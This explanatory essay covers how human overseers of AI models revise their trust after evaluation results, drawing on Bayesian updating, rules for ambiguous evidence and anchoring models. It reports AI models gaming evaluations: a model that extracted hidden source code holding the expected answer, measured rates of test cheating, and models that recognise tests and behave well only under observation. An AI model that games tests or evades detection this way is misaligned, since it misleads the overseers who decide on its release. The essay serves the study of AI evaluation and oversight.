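# How human overseers update their trust in AI models when new test results arrive

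## What does a test result tell an overseer, and what does it leave out?

An overseer is anyone who has to judge whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model will do what it should and avoid doing what it shouldn't, both before its release and for as long as it is in use. Overseers include safety reviewers at the company releasing the model, regulators, outside evaluators, and employees responsible for the model at firms that buy access to it. They cannot determine how a model will behave in the future by looking inside it, so they rely heavily on tests. Researchers call these tests evaluations, or benchmarks if they have a fixed set of tasks and a score.

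A reviewer must decide whether to approve a new model. Based on the developer's documents and how the previous version behaved, she estimates a 90% chance that the new one is safe to release. She then learns that it passed a safety test. How confident should she be now?

The 90% is her trust in the model, a belief expressed as a probability. Reliance is how she acts on that trust, such as by approving the release or using the model's output herself. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. At 90% she may still block the release because a one-in-ten chance of serious harm is too high for her, and at 60% she may let a few customers use the model under close watch. Her belief before the result arrives is her prior, and her belief afterwards is her posterior.

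Whether a pass should raise her number, and by how much, depends on how often a safe model would pass this test and how often an unsafe one would. She can't get either probability from the pass alone, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a prior with new evidence, needs both. If nearly every model passes, safe or not, she has learned almost nothing and should stay near 90%. If unsafe models almost always fail, the pass is strong evidence.

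Those two probabilities depend on the test-generating process, which is everything between the model and the reported result: the tasks, the software, the scoring, the effort and the choice of what to publish. Economists speak of a data-generating process, and Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, call one unknown when a person has no likelihood function for it, nor even a set of candidates. A likelihood function gives the probability of each message in each state of the world. A test is opaque to the reviewer in this sense if she cannot say how probable a pass would be from a safe model and from an unsafe one. The same test may be fairly clear to the engineer who ran it but opaque to someone who reads only the launch announcement.

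### What the reviewer may not see

Test designers choose the tasks, which are always a small sample of what users will ask. Sometimes readers cannot tell what the tasks were. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that, without an example, outsiders cannot tell whether the questions require recalling facts or planning. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, argues more generally in a policy brief that people now treat benchmark scores as a proxy for real-world usefulness, often without sufficient evidence that the scores predict it. The problem is worse for safety, because one overlooked kind of request can be enough to cause harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example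 of a system that reliably supplied bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw that people discovered only after its release.

A test result also depends on the software around the model, which engineers call a harness or scaffold. This software determines what tools the model has and what it can carry over from one step to the next. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) note in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that laboratories reporting the same benchmark may use different versions, tools and settings.

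Scoring rules can hide a real difference between models. In OpenAI's report on its o3 model, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which built the test, later ran both models in the harder format it recommends, where the model must find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report, as Reed and colleagues note. An overseer who saw only OpenAI's scores would have had no reason to think o3 knew more virology than o1.

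A test result also depends on elicitation, the work testers do to draw out what a model can do. They can write better prompts, provide more tools, allow longer reasoning or let the model make repeated attempts. Weak elicitation gives a low score, and on a test for dangerous abilities a low score counts as a pass. A pass could therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers didn't try hard enough to draw it out. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites work on multi-step tasks in which differences in elicitation changed measured ability much more than differences between model versions did. It also reports an audit of academic papers that evaluate language models. Of the full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether that reasoning was on or off.

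Contamination usually has the opposite effect and raises scores. If the test questions and their answers were in the training data, the model can score well by recall. Even when they weren't, developers often "teach to the test" with lookalike material, as Manheim observes in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*. An inflated score makes a model look more useful or more dangerous than it is, depending on which kind of skill the test measures. A reviewer therefore cannot simply mark every result down. She would need to know which distortion affected the score and what sort of test it was.

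Somebody also decides which results the overseer sees. A developer can run ten tests and publish seven. Outside evaluators can also be limited in what they publish. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models (the most capable of their day), assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published post. METR says there was an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the assessment as robust formal oversight. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes stronger terms for a broader METR risk report, for which four developers gave access to non-public information without requiring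 approval of the text. Even there, METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers could not tell how many cuts there were.

Finally, the model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently there. A model that behaved well only under observation would pass, but this would be weak evidence of how it would behave after release. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. Sol's misconduct was fairly overt, which METR took as a sign that OpenAI could catch worse misconduct. If later models showed far less misconduct, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. An overseer who takes that possibility seriously may have no reason to trust a model more after a cleaner result.

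### Two results from 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. It measures whether the model works out how to win, and how many actions it takes compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

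The lower score came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The higher one came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI built for its own model to preserve the model's internal reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. Reasoning effort mattered only on the Standard harness, where the score ranged from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With reasoning switched off, it was 35.2%, oddly higher than at the low setting. On the Provider Adapter, the score never fell below 96.7%.

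Both numbers are correct. ARC Prize treats them as answers to separate questions: how models compare under equal conditions, and how well a model does with the harness its maker designed for it. An overseer needs the 62.7% score to rank Astra against a competitor. If she is worried about what customers could do with the finished product, she should probably start from 99.9%, provided the product includes the harness's features. She can't tell which question a score answers unless she knows which harness was used.

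TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how a comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol spread without the names of the harnesses. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, so the fair comparison still showed an enormous jump. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. On its launch page, OpenAI quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, a figure from the Provider Adapter runs. OpenAI also invited customers there to "delegate tasks with greater confidence", which both makes a claim about trust and encourages reliance.

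In the other case, the model and the runs stayed the same and only the scoring changed. METR measures a "50% time horizon", which is the estimated time a human would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time, not how long the AI itself runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

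METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that a horizon of 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

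Each rule has a drawback. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, although an overseer worried about break-ins might regard finding the hidden answer as an ability too. Throwing the attempts out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR called none of the three numbers robust. It still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend in AI capabilities. In the reviewer's terms, the test produced no usable result, so METR relied on its prior and on other evidence.

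The scoring rule will matter more for some models than for others. Later tests by the startup Gray Swan found rates of this sort of gaming from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which cites TechCrunch's coverage. Gray Swan used its own scenarios, so the rates may not carry over to METR's tasks. But how testers score the cheating could decide the result for a model that cheats 62.8% of the time, while an overseer could nearly ignore it at 0.8%.

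### How much do evaluation reports disclose?

ARC Prize and METR published their test conditions in detail, but most results come with much less information. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected 101,955 publicly reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one of a minimal set of details needed to rerun the test. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' records had 16.6% of the basic fields filled on average, and the developers' records had none filled.

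The 96.5% is probably less alarming than it looks. Most of it comes from two missing settings, the limit on answer length and the "temperature", which governs how random the model's output is, and an overseer can often manage without them. The records also come from public sources, so a regulator with access to a developer's files may see much more. And Reuel and colleagues count filled fields, which doesn't measure the quality of the test. Two of their other findings matter more to the reviewer. For benchmarks in which a model acts over many steps, like those in the ARC Prize and METR cases, every record lacked the evaluation plan and the limits placed on the run. And for 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results, so there was usually no second score to check against. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores diverged by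 more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of the 181 groups of results.

Developers' own safety reports contain more than a leaderboard entry does, but they leave out important information. Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against a published checklist for chemical and biological tests. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what results would have led the developer to the opposite conclusion. The last omission may be the most serious for the reviewer, because such a statement would come closer than anything else in a safety report to answering her question about how an unsafe model would have scored.

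Three reports on one kind of risk, now well over a year old, are weak evidence about the industry, and the authors' impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time. But the average score on a broader measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile from what companies disclose, fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) cautions that the 2025 edition added new indicators and new companies, so part of the fall may come from those changes. Companies also release some models without publishing any safety results. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found a published safety result for 31 of 857 releases by nine Chinese companies. The firm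 gave no comparable figure for American companies, and private tests may exist.

Companies can have good reasons to withhold details of a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which openness helps outsiders hold a company to account and secrecy keeps knowledge from people who would misuse it. A full description of how testers got dangerous biological information out of a model would help those people, and a published test question may end up in the next model's training data. A reviewer therefore can't assume that every missing detail hides bad news, and some details will stay missing even if everyone behaves well.

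### Beliefs about the world and beliefs about the AI

Psychologists and economists have run many experiments on how people revise a belief after a message from a source they do not understand. When the source is an AI, the belief is usually about something other than the AI. For example, Kovach and colleagues showed 377 US residents photographs of faces and asked how probable it was that each person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then gave its verdict, and the participants stated the probability again. The researchers waited until the end, after 160 photographs, to ask in a survey how accurate the AI was, and they did not pay participants for accurate answers to the survey. The data therefore cannot show how anyone's trust in the AI rose or fell during the experiment.

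The reviewer uses a test result to revise her belief about the AI itself. A participant who wonders how often the assistant is right has the same sort of problem as a reviewer who wonders how often the test is right, so people probably handle the two in somewhat similar ways. A single message can also change both what someone believes about its subject and how much she trusts its source. Someone who is certain that a face belongs to a forty-year-old, and gets the answer "More likely Under 21", may keep her view of the face and think less of the AI.

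Still, results about photographs apply to overseers only by analogy. Participants judge each photograph separately, so a mistake about one doesn't affect the next. A reviewer's posterior after one test becomes her prior for the next, so an error can persist for as long as she oversees the model. A model may also act differently because it is being tested, which a face in a photograph can't do. Finally, the researchers had no stake in which verdict a participant saw, while the company that sends the reviewer a test result often wants the model released.

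## How should belief change when the making of a test is unknown?

Suppose for a moment that the reviewer does know the two probabilities she was missing. A safe model passes this test 95% of the time, and an unsafe one passes 30% of the time. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in odds, and her 90% prior means odds of 9 to 1 that the model is safe. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is from a safe model than from an unsafe one. The rule is then a single multiplication:

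posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For a pass, the ratio is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. Her odds rise to 28.5 to 1, a probability of about 97%. For a failure, the ratio is 0.05/0.70, or 1/14, and her trust drops to about 39%. A failure lowers her trust by 51 percentage points, while a pass raises it by only 7, partly because her trust was already high and partly because a failure on this test is stronger evidence than a pass.

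Now suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the test is blunt, meaning that an unsafe model passes as often as a safe one. Her probability that an unsafe model passes should then be the average of 30% and 95%, or 62.5%. A pass now raises her confidence that the model is safe to about 93%, and a failure lowers it to about 55%. Her doubt reduces the effect of both results, but she still shouldn't ignore the test, because a failure lowers her confidence by 35 points.

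### What the result tells her about the test

The reviewer is uncertain about both the model and the test, and the result is evidence about both. A blunt test fails 5% of all models, while a sharp one fails 5% of safe models and 70% of unsafe ones, or 11.5% overall given her prior. A failure is therefore more than twice as likely if the test is sharp, so it should raise her probability that the test is sharp from 50% to 70%. Revising both beliefs together is called joint inference.

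*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) gives the general formula. A person gives a weight τ (tau) to the process she has heard about and the remaining weight to an alternative process. After a result, each weight changes in proportion to how probable that process made the result. She becomes more confident in the process she heard about if it made the result more probable than the alternative did, and less confident if it made the result less probable.

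The reviewer's update depends at least as much on what she thinks might be wrong with the test as on how likely she thinks that problem is. Suppose she is 90% sure that the test works as stated, but sees a 10% chance that a software fault is making it fail half of all models at random. If the model failed, her confidence in the test would drop from 90% to 67%, and her trust in the model would fall only to 56%. She would keep about as much trust in the model as if she had seen a 50% chance that the test was blunt.

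Or suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer would announce a pass whatever happened. Noor and Yang give a similar example of a sender who always reports the favourable signal. An announced pass takes her to 93%, much as with the blunt test. But an announced failure takes her down to 39%, as if she had no doubts, because such a developer would never have announced one. How she should react to a result therefore depends on what kind of doubt she has about the test.

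When someone doubts the stated process, how surprising a result is should also affect their belief. With complete confidence in the process, only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so a failure on a test that fails 5% of safe models and 70% of unsafe ones gives the same posterior as a failure on a test that fails 0.5% and 7%. Noor and Yang call this property Homogeneity and show that it distinguishes complete trust in a process from partial trust. In their example, a text message asking for money raises the worry that the sender is in trouble if it comes from a relative, but suggests a scam if it comes from an acquaintance, who would hardly ever ask. The reviewer with a 10% suspicion of a software fault should likewise suspect a fault more when the test rarely fails any model. Her trust in the model should fall only to 81% after a failure on the 0.5% and 7% test, compared with 56%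 after a failure on the ordinary one.

Joint inference can also increase disagreement between overseers. Suppose a colleague shares the reviewer's suspicion of a fault but starts with only a 10% belief that the model is safe. She expects the model to fail, so when it does, her confidence in the test rises from 90% to 92%, while the reviewer's falls to 67%. Both have followed Bayes' rule, but to an outsider each seems to be judging the test by whether it agreed with her.

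### When nothing limits the process

All of these calculations needed an alternative with definite numbers. If the reviewer may believe anything about how the test works, Bayes' rule allows almost any change in her confidence that the model is safe. She can correctly move from 90% to 99% after a pass if she thinks unsafe models pass about 9% of the time. She can also correctly drop to 50% after a pass if she thinks an unsafe model is nine times as likely to pass as a safe one, perhaps because unsafe models recognise tests and behave perfectly in them.

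Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, show that "anything goes" in laboratory experiments that don't limit what participants believe about the set-up. Behaviour that looks like overconfidence or stubbornness is then consistent with standard updating under some belief about where the information came from. Standard updating makes testable predictions when the experiment restricts those beliefs, and Shmaya and Yariv suggest doing this by generating the information during the session.

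*The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) gives a stronger result, even though it assumes the analyst can observe, without error, the beliefs of a large group of people who share a prior and an updating rule. If there are finitely many possible states and the prior gives each of them some probability, no pattern of posteriors can show that the group isn't Bayesian.

A reviewer whose trust in a model rises after every test result can still be a Bayesian. Suppose her trust goes from 90% to 95% after a pass and to 92% after a failure. A Bayesian can't expect her trust to rise on average, since she would then have raised it already. But this reviewer may also have expected a third outcome, such as the model attacking the test system, which would have sent her trust to near zero but happened not to occur. Molavi allows this defence. He points out that Shmaya and Yariv's condition is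 tighter because it requires people to expect only results that can really occur. He adds that economists who want the average posterior to equal the prior must also assume that people know how often each result occurs.

Some restrictions remain. A prior of exactly 0 or 1 can't change, because multiplying zero odds by any ratio gives zero. Kovach and colleagues found that participants often moved well away from extreme beliefs about a face when the AI contradicted them, and they count this against the Bayesian account. This is good evidence, but participants who set a slider to 0% may only have meant "very unlikely", and Bayes' rule lets a belief of 0.4% move. *Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025), a later version of the theory, adds that the posterior for a quantity with no upper limit can't have heavier tails than the prior. Roughly, this means that the posterior can't give extreme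 values vastly more weight than they had before. Neither restriction applies to a reviewer who is 90% sure that a model is safe.

When a test is opaque, calling someone's revision Bayesian explains very little, and calling it un-Bayesian usually requires assuming something about what they believed. In practice, the reviewer can't use Bayes' rule to revise her 90% estimate until she puts some limits on how the test might work.

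### Rules for a test that is only partly understood

Suppose the reviewer is confident that a safe model passes 95% of the time. She knows only that an unsafe model passes between 30% and 95% of the time, and she has no basis for saying which values in that range are more probable. This uncertainty about the probabilities themselves is called ambiguity, and theorists have proposed several ways to handle it.

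She could keep every process in the range and apply Bayes' rule to each. Cheng (2021), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, calls this full Bayesian updating and traces its standard justification to Pires in 2002. After a pass, she would hold a range from 90% to 97%, and after a failure, one from 39% to 90%. This way she doesn't claim to know more than she does. But she began with a single number, and a failure leaves her with a range 51 points wide. If she then acts on the worst value in her range, as the decision rule in Cheng's paper requires, a pass leaves her trust unchanged at 90%, while a failure lowers it to 39%.

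This rule can also be exploited. Cheng discusses earlier work in which a sender who knows that the receiver updates on every process does better with deliberately ambiguous messages than with any clear ones. He shows that this scheme backfires if the receiver is even slightly willing to discard processes that predicted the message badly. He then constructs another scheme that works regardless, so being willing to discard processes does not fully protect against a developer who benefits from vagueness.

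Maximum likelihood updating goes to the other extreme and keeps only the processes that gave the observed result the highest probability. After a pass, the reviewer would conclude that the test is blunt, because a test that passes nearly every model is the most likely to produce a pass, and she would stay at 90%. After a failure, she would conclude that the test is as sharp as it could be, and drop to 39%. She gets a definite answer either way, but her view of the test depends entirely on the result. People seem to find this reasoning natural. In the experiments reported in *Weighting Competing Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2026), the most common rule was to give full weight to whichever process fitted the data best.

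More seriously, the best-fitting process can be the wrong one even with unlimited data. *Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty* (Cheng, 2022) gives an example with film recommendations. Netflix can recommend a standard film, which half of users will like, or a personalised one. If the personalised film is a good match, each user likes it with a probability between 60% and 100%, which can differ between users. If it is a mismatch, each user likes it with probability one third.

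Suppose it really is a mismatch, and about a third of users like the film. That should rule out the good-match theory, which never puts the chance of a user liking it below 60%. But the theory allows this chance to be chosen separately for each user after seeing the data, at 100% for everyone who liked the film and 60% for everyone who didn't. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to users' actual responses is then about 0.543, against 0.529 for the truth. The gap compounds as users are added, so more data makes the false theory look better. Netflix would recommend the personalised film and do worse than if it had never looked at the data. Cheng shows that ordinary Bayesian updating over a set of this kind can fail in the same way.

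An overseer gives a model the same freedom if she accepts a separate excuse for every failed test item, such as an ambiguous prompt or a software bug. Cheng's remedy, which he calls average-then-update, is to check a theory's average prediction against the overall frequency. The good-match theory fails this check because it predicts an average of at least 60% and the observed frequency is 33%. In a common model of noisy signals, someone using this rule also learns considerably more than someone using full Bayesian updating. But the rule needs many observations, so it does little for a reviewer who has only one pass or one failure.

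Cheng also proposes a compromise for people who want to discard implausible processes without keeping only the best predictors. They can shrink the set part of the way towards those predictors. If the reviewer shrinks it halfway, her range is 90% to 93% after a pass and 39% to 55% after a failure. She has to choose how far to shrink the set, since the theory doesn't determine the right amount.

Another approach, minimax regret, is to limit how far an overseer's belief could be from the one she would hold if she knew how the test worked. In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) measure regret by the distance between these two beliefs and choose the rule whose worst expected regret is smallest. In their simplest case, someone starts at 50% and receives one signal whose accuracy could be anything from 50% (useless) to 100% (perfect). After a favourable signal, an informed person's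 belief could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. The rule is to move to 75%, which is never more than 25 points from the informed belief. After an unfavourable signal, the rule is to move to 25%.

The method also works for the reviewer's case, which is less symmetrical. If she measures regret by squared error, she should move to about 93% after a pass and 58% after a failure. An ordinary Bayesian would reach the same numbers by giving a 42% chance to the sharpest possible test and 58% to the bluntest. Che and colleagues prefer minimizing regret to guarding against the lowest payoff because the payoff is lowest when the test is useless, and someone who always plans for a useless test will ignore every result.

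The drawback is slow learning. In the worst case, the more results there are, the closer each one is to being uninformative, so even unlimited data doesn't remove all regret. If the real test is fixed and at least slightly informative, the person eventually learns the truth, but with large samples she always infers less than she should. Her error shrinks exponentially with the square root of the number of results, while the error of someone who knows how the test was made shrinks exponentially with the number itself. Multiplying the number of results by a hundred therefore has roughly the same effect on her error as multiplying it by ten has on the informed person's.

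The version of the theory with these exact numbers also assumes that a favourable signal is never evidence for the unfavourable state. That is reasonable for most tests, but harder to defend when a model may recognise a safety test and behave well only during the test. This is one of the cases where an overseer would most like help.

Finally, she could use Noor and Yang's partial trust approach, as the earlier calculations did. With half her weight on the stated rates and half on a blunt test, her belief moves to 93% after a pass and 55% after a failure. Noor and Yang justify this approach by listing the properties that characterise Bayesian updating and dropping only Homogeneity, which they identify with complete trust. Anyone who accepts the remaining properties must update as if she were mixing the stated process with one fixed alternative. On this view, someone who doubts a test should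 consider a wider set of possibilities and still use Bayes' rule.

One objection to Noor and Yang's rule is that she has to supply the weight and the alternative, and an opaque test gives her no basis for choosing either. The choice matters. In the earlier examples, a 50% doubt left her at 55% after a failure if she suspected a blunt test, and at 39% if she suspected a developer who only announces passes. The rule also keeps the weight and the alternative fixed whatever process the sender describes. Noor and Yang acknowledge that a developer who claims that its test catches 99.9% of unsafe models may deserve less belief because of the claim, and that a dishonest sender may change its behaviour to suit the test it has announced. They therefore apply the rule only to a set of claims that are all about equally credible.

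| Rule | Trust after a pass | Trust after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Take the stated rates at face value | 97% | 39% |
| Update on every process in the range | 90% to 97% | 39% to 90% |
| Keep only the best predictor | 90% | 39% |
| Minimax regret | 93% | 58% |
| Half weight on the stated rates, half on a blunt test | 93% | 55% |

The rules give nearly the same answer after a pass, because a reviewer who starts at 90% has little room to rise. But if she needs 95% to approve a release, even this small difference matters, because taking the stated rates at face value gets her there and the other rules that give a single number don't. The answers differ much more after a failure. For a single result, partial trust is probably the most useful of these rules, because it makes her say what else could have produced the result. The range from full Bayesian updating is a good check on partial trust,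 because it shows how much her answer depends on the weight she chose.

### A formula for what people actually do

These rules are advice. To describe how people really revise their beliefs, economists often use a looser form of Bayes' rule that Grether introduced in 1980. It is simplest in logarithms, which turn the multiplication of odds into addition:

log posterior odds = α + β₁ × log likelihood ratio + β₂ × log prior odds

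Bayes' rule is the special case in which β₁ and β₂ are both 1 and α is 0. The weight β₁ controls how strongly the new evidence counts. A person underreacts to the evidence if β₁ is below 1 and overreacts if it is above 1. The weight β₂ controls how strongly the prior counts. If it is below 1, the person makes too little use of what she believed before, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. The constant α is a bias towards one answer whatever the evidence, such as wishful thinking. Grether's formula had no α. Kovach and colleagues include it and call the wider version quasi-Bayesian.

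They fitted it to 60,252 pairs of beliefs from their experiment with photographs. These beliefs were about a person's age, not about the AI. The weight was 0.51 on the AI's advice and 0.78 on the person's prior, with a small pull of 0.14 towards "over 21". People underweighted both, and the advice more than their prior. Researchers call this pattern automation neglect, and the opposite pattern automation bias.

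If the reviewer had the same two weights and no pull either way, a pass would take her from 90% to only 91%, and a failure would take her to 59%. The low weight on the prior moves every belief towards 50%, so even a result with no information would lower her trust from 90% to 85%. If she had started above about 93.5%, a pass would have made her less confident in the model. Real people may well not behave this way, which is a reason for caution about the formula when beliefs are already strong.

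The weights are also hard to interpret. Kovach and colleagues note that someone with a low β₁ may know how informative the evidence is and fail to use it properly, or may be a good Bayesian with only a rough idea of how informative it is. An overseer who barely reacts to a test may therefore be making a mistake or have a sensible doubt about the test.

Seeing her react to both a pass and a failure would help to separate the two. The reviewer with a 50% suspicion that the test is blunt, for example, moves to 93% after a pass and 55% after a failure. A researcher who took the stated rates as correct, and assumed that she weighted her prior properly, would estimate β₁ at 0.36 from the pass and 0.76 from the failure, so no single weight on the evidence reproduces her doubt. Adding α makes both results fit, but the researcher would then report a pull towards "unsafe" in a reviewer who has none.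 The formula also cannot represent the suspicion that a very rare result arouses, because it uses only the ratio of the two probabilities. Noor and Yang point out that all the well-known alternatives to Bayes' rule they survey, including Grether's, share this limitation.

The right update also depends on where the prior came from. Kovach and colleagues assume, in the main version of their formula, that people treat the AI's advice as independent of what they saw in the photograph, given the person's true age. If a beard in the photograph misleads both the AI and the participant, the advice should change the participant's estimate less than the AI's accuracy alone would justify. The reviewer has the same problem if her 90% already rests on the developer's account of similar tests. A new pass then partly repeats what she knew, and multiplying by the full ratio of 3.2 would count some of the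 evidence twice.

Above all, the formula requires a likelihood ratio, which a person facing an opaque source doesn't have. When Kovach and colleagues fitted the formula, they used the AI's true rates even for the 189 participants they had told nothing about the AI's accuracy.

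## How do anchor-and-adjustment accounts describe revision?

A reviewer can start from what she already believes and move part of the way towards what a new result suggests. Psychologists call this anchoring and adjustment, and the present belief is the anchor. An account of this kind needs to specify only the direction and size of the move, not a likelihood ratio. It can therefore describe a reviewer who has no idea how often an unsafe model would pass, but it can't be used to judge whether she moved the right distance.

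### Two kinds of anchor

Tversky and Kahneman made the idea famous in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). In one demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The wheel carried no information about the United Nations, so it should not have affected the estimates.

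The reviewer's 90% is an anchor in a different sense. It sums up what she already knew about the model, and she would also have to start from it under Bayes' rule. *A Functional Model of Sensemaking in a Neurocognitive Architecture* describes this second kind of anchoring, in which people form a belief from initial evidence and then give that belief too much weight relative to later evidence. The reviewer is right to start from 90%, but she makes a mistake if she stays too close to it after a failure.

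The wheel-of-fortune experiment is therefore poor evidence that overseers cling to their earlier opinions. It better supports the worry that a reviewer who has just read a headline score of 99.9% on a games benchmark may give a higher number when asked how likely the model is to be safe.

### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, gave the second kind of anchoring a precise form. Beliefs run from 0 to 1, and each new piece of evidence changes them like this:

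new belief = old belief + weight × (evidence − reference point)

The reference point depends on how the person reads the evidence. In the model's evaluation mode, she reads each item as counting for or against a claim, on a scale from −1 to +1, and the reference point is zero. A pass or a failure on a safety test fits this mode. In the estimation mode, she reads each item as a position between 0 and 1 and compares it with her current belief, which is the reference point. An outside assessor's estimate of a 70% chance of safety would fit this mode.

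The weight depends on the old belief and on whether the news is good or bad:

weight for bad news = α × old belief

weight for good news = β × (1 − old belief)

Here α and β are the person's sensitivities to bad and good news, each between 0 and 1. (They differ from the α and β₁ in Grether's formula.) Bad news has more effect on someone whose belief is high, and good news has more effect on someone whose belief is low.

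Suppose both sensitivities are 1 and the reviewer reads a failure as evidence of strength −0.5. If her trust is 50%, it falls by 25 points to 25%. If her trust is 90%, it falls by 45 points to 45%. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues state the general hypothesis in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*: the larger the anchor, the greater the impact of the same piece of disconfirming information.

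Under Bayes' rule, a failure also reduces trust more when trust starts higher, but only up to a point. A failure with a likelihood ratio of one third takes a Bayesian from 50% to 25%, the same as in the example, but from 90% to only 75% and from 99% to 97%. The loss is greatest when she starts at about 63%, and shrinks above that. In the belief-adjustment model, the loss keeps growing as initial trust rises, so someone at 99% would drop to 49.5%.

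That difference would make a good test, but the strength of the evidence in the model is the person's own judgment of it. Someone who is 99% sure may read the failure as a glitch and give it a strength of −0.1, in which case her confidence falls by only about 10 points.

### Why order matters

With full sensitivity, good news of strength 0.5 halves the distance between a belief and 1, and bad news of the same strength halves the belief. Two good results halve the same distance twice, so their order makes no difference, and the same is true of two bad results. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) sets out for accountants the prediction that order has no effect when all the evidence points the same way.

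The order of mixed results matters, because good news halves the belief's distance from 100%, while bad news halves the belief itself. If an overseer starts at 50%, good news raises the belief to 75%, and bad news then lowers it to 37.5%. In the opposite order, the belief falls to 25% and then rises to 62.5%. The final beliefs differ by 25 points because the later result has more influence, which psychologists call a recency effect. When earlier evidence has more influence, they call it a primacy effect.

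The gap between the two orders is the product of the two strengths, each multiplied by its sensitivity, and doesn't depend on where the person started. A reviewer who started at 90% would end at 47.5% after a pass followed by a failure and at 72.5% after a failure followed by a pass, again a gap of 25 points. Full sensitivity is an extreme assumption, though. With α and β both at 0.5, the gap would be only about 6 points.

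Strong conflicting results should therefore produce larger order effects than weak ones. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments on evaluation tasks that support this prediction. Participants gave more weight to later evidence when the evidence was mixed, and this effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in subjective value. The effect remained significant even after the researchers trained participants in the task.

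In the estimation mode, the order of the evidence can matter even when all of it points the same way. Suppose a reviewer who is fully sensitive to good news starts at a 50% chance that a model is safe, then hears from two assessors. If the first puts the chance at 70% and the second at 90%, she moves to 60% and then to 72%. If she hears the 90% estimate first, she moves to 70% and stays there after hearing the 70% estimate.

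For a Bayesian, the order of the results doesn't matter if they are independent given whether the model is safe. Each result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, and the product is the same in any order. With ratios of 3 and one third, the overseer returns to 50% either way. This assumes that both tests examined the same version of the model. If the developer retrained it between tests, only the second result describes the version she has to judge, so she would be right to give that result more weight. A recency effect is therefore clearly a mistake only if the order carries no information.

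### When early evidence should dominate

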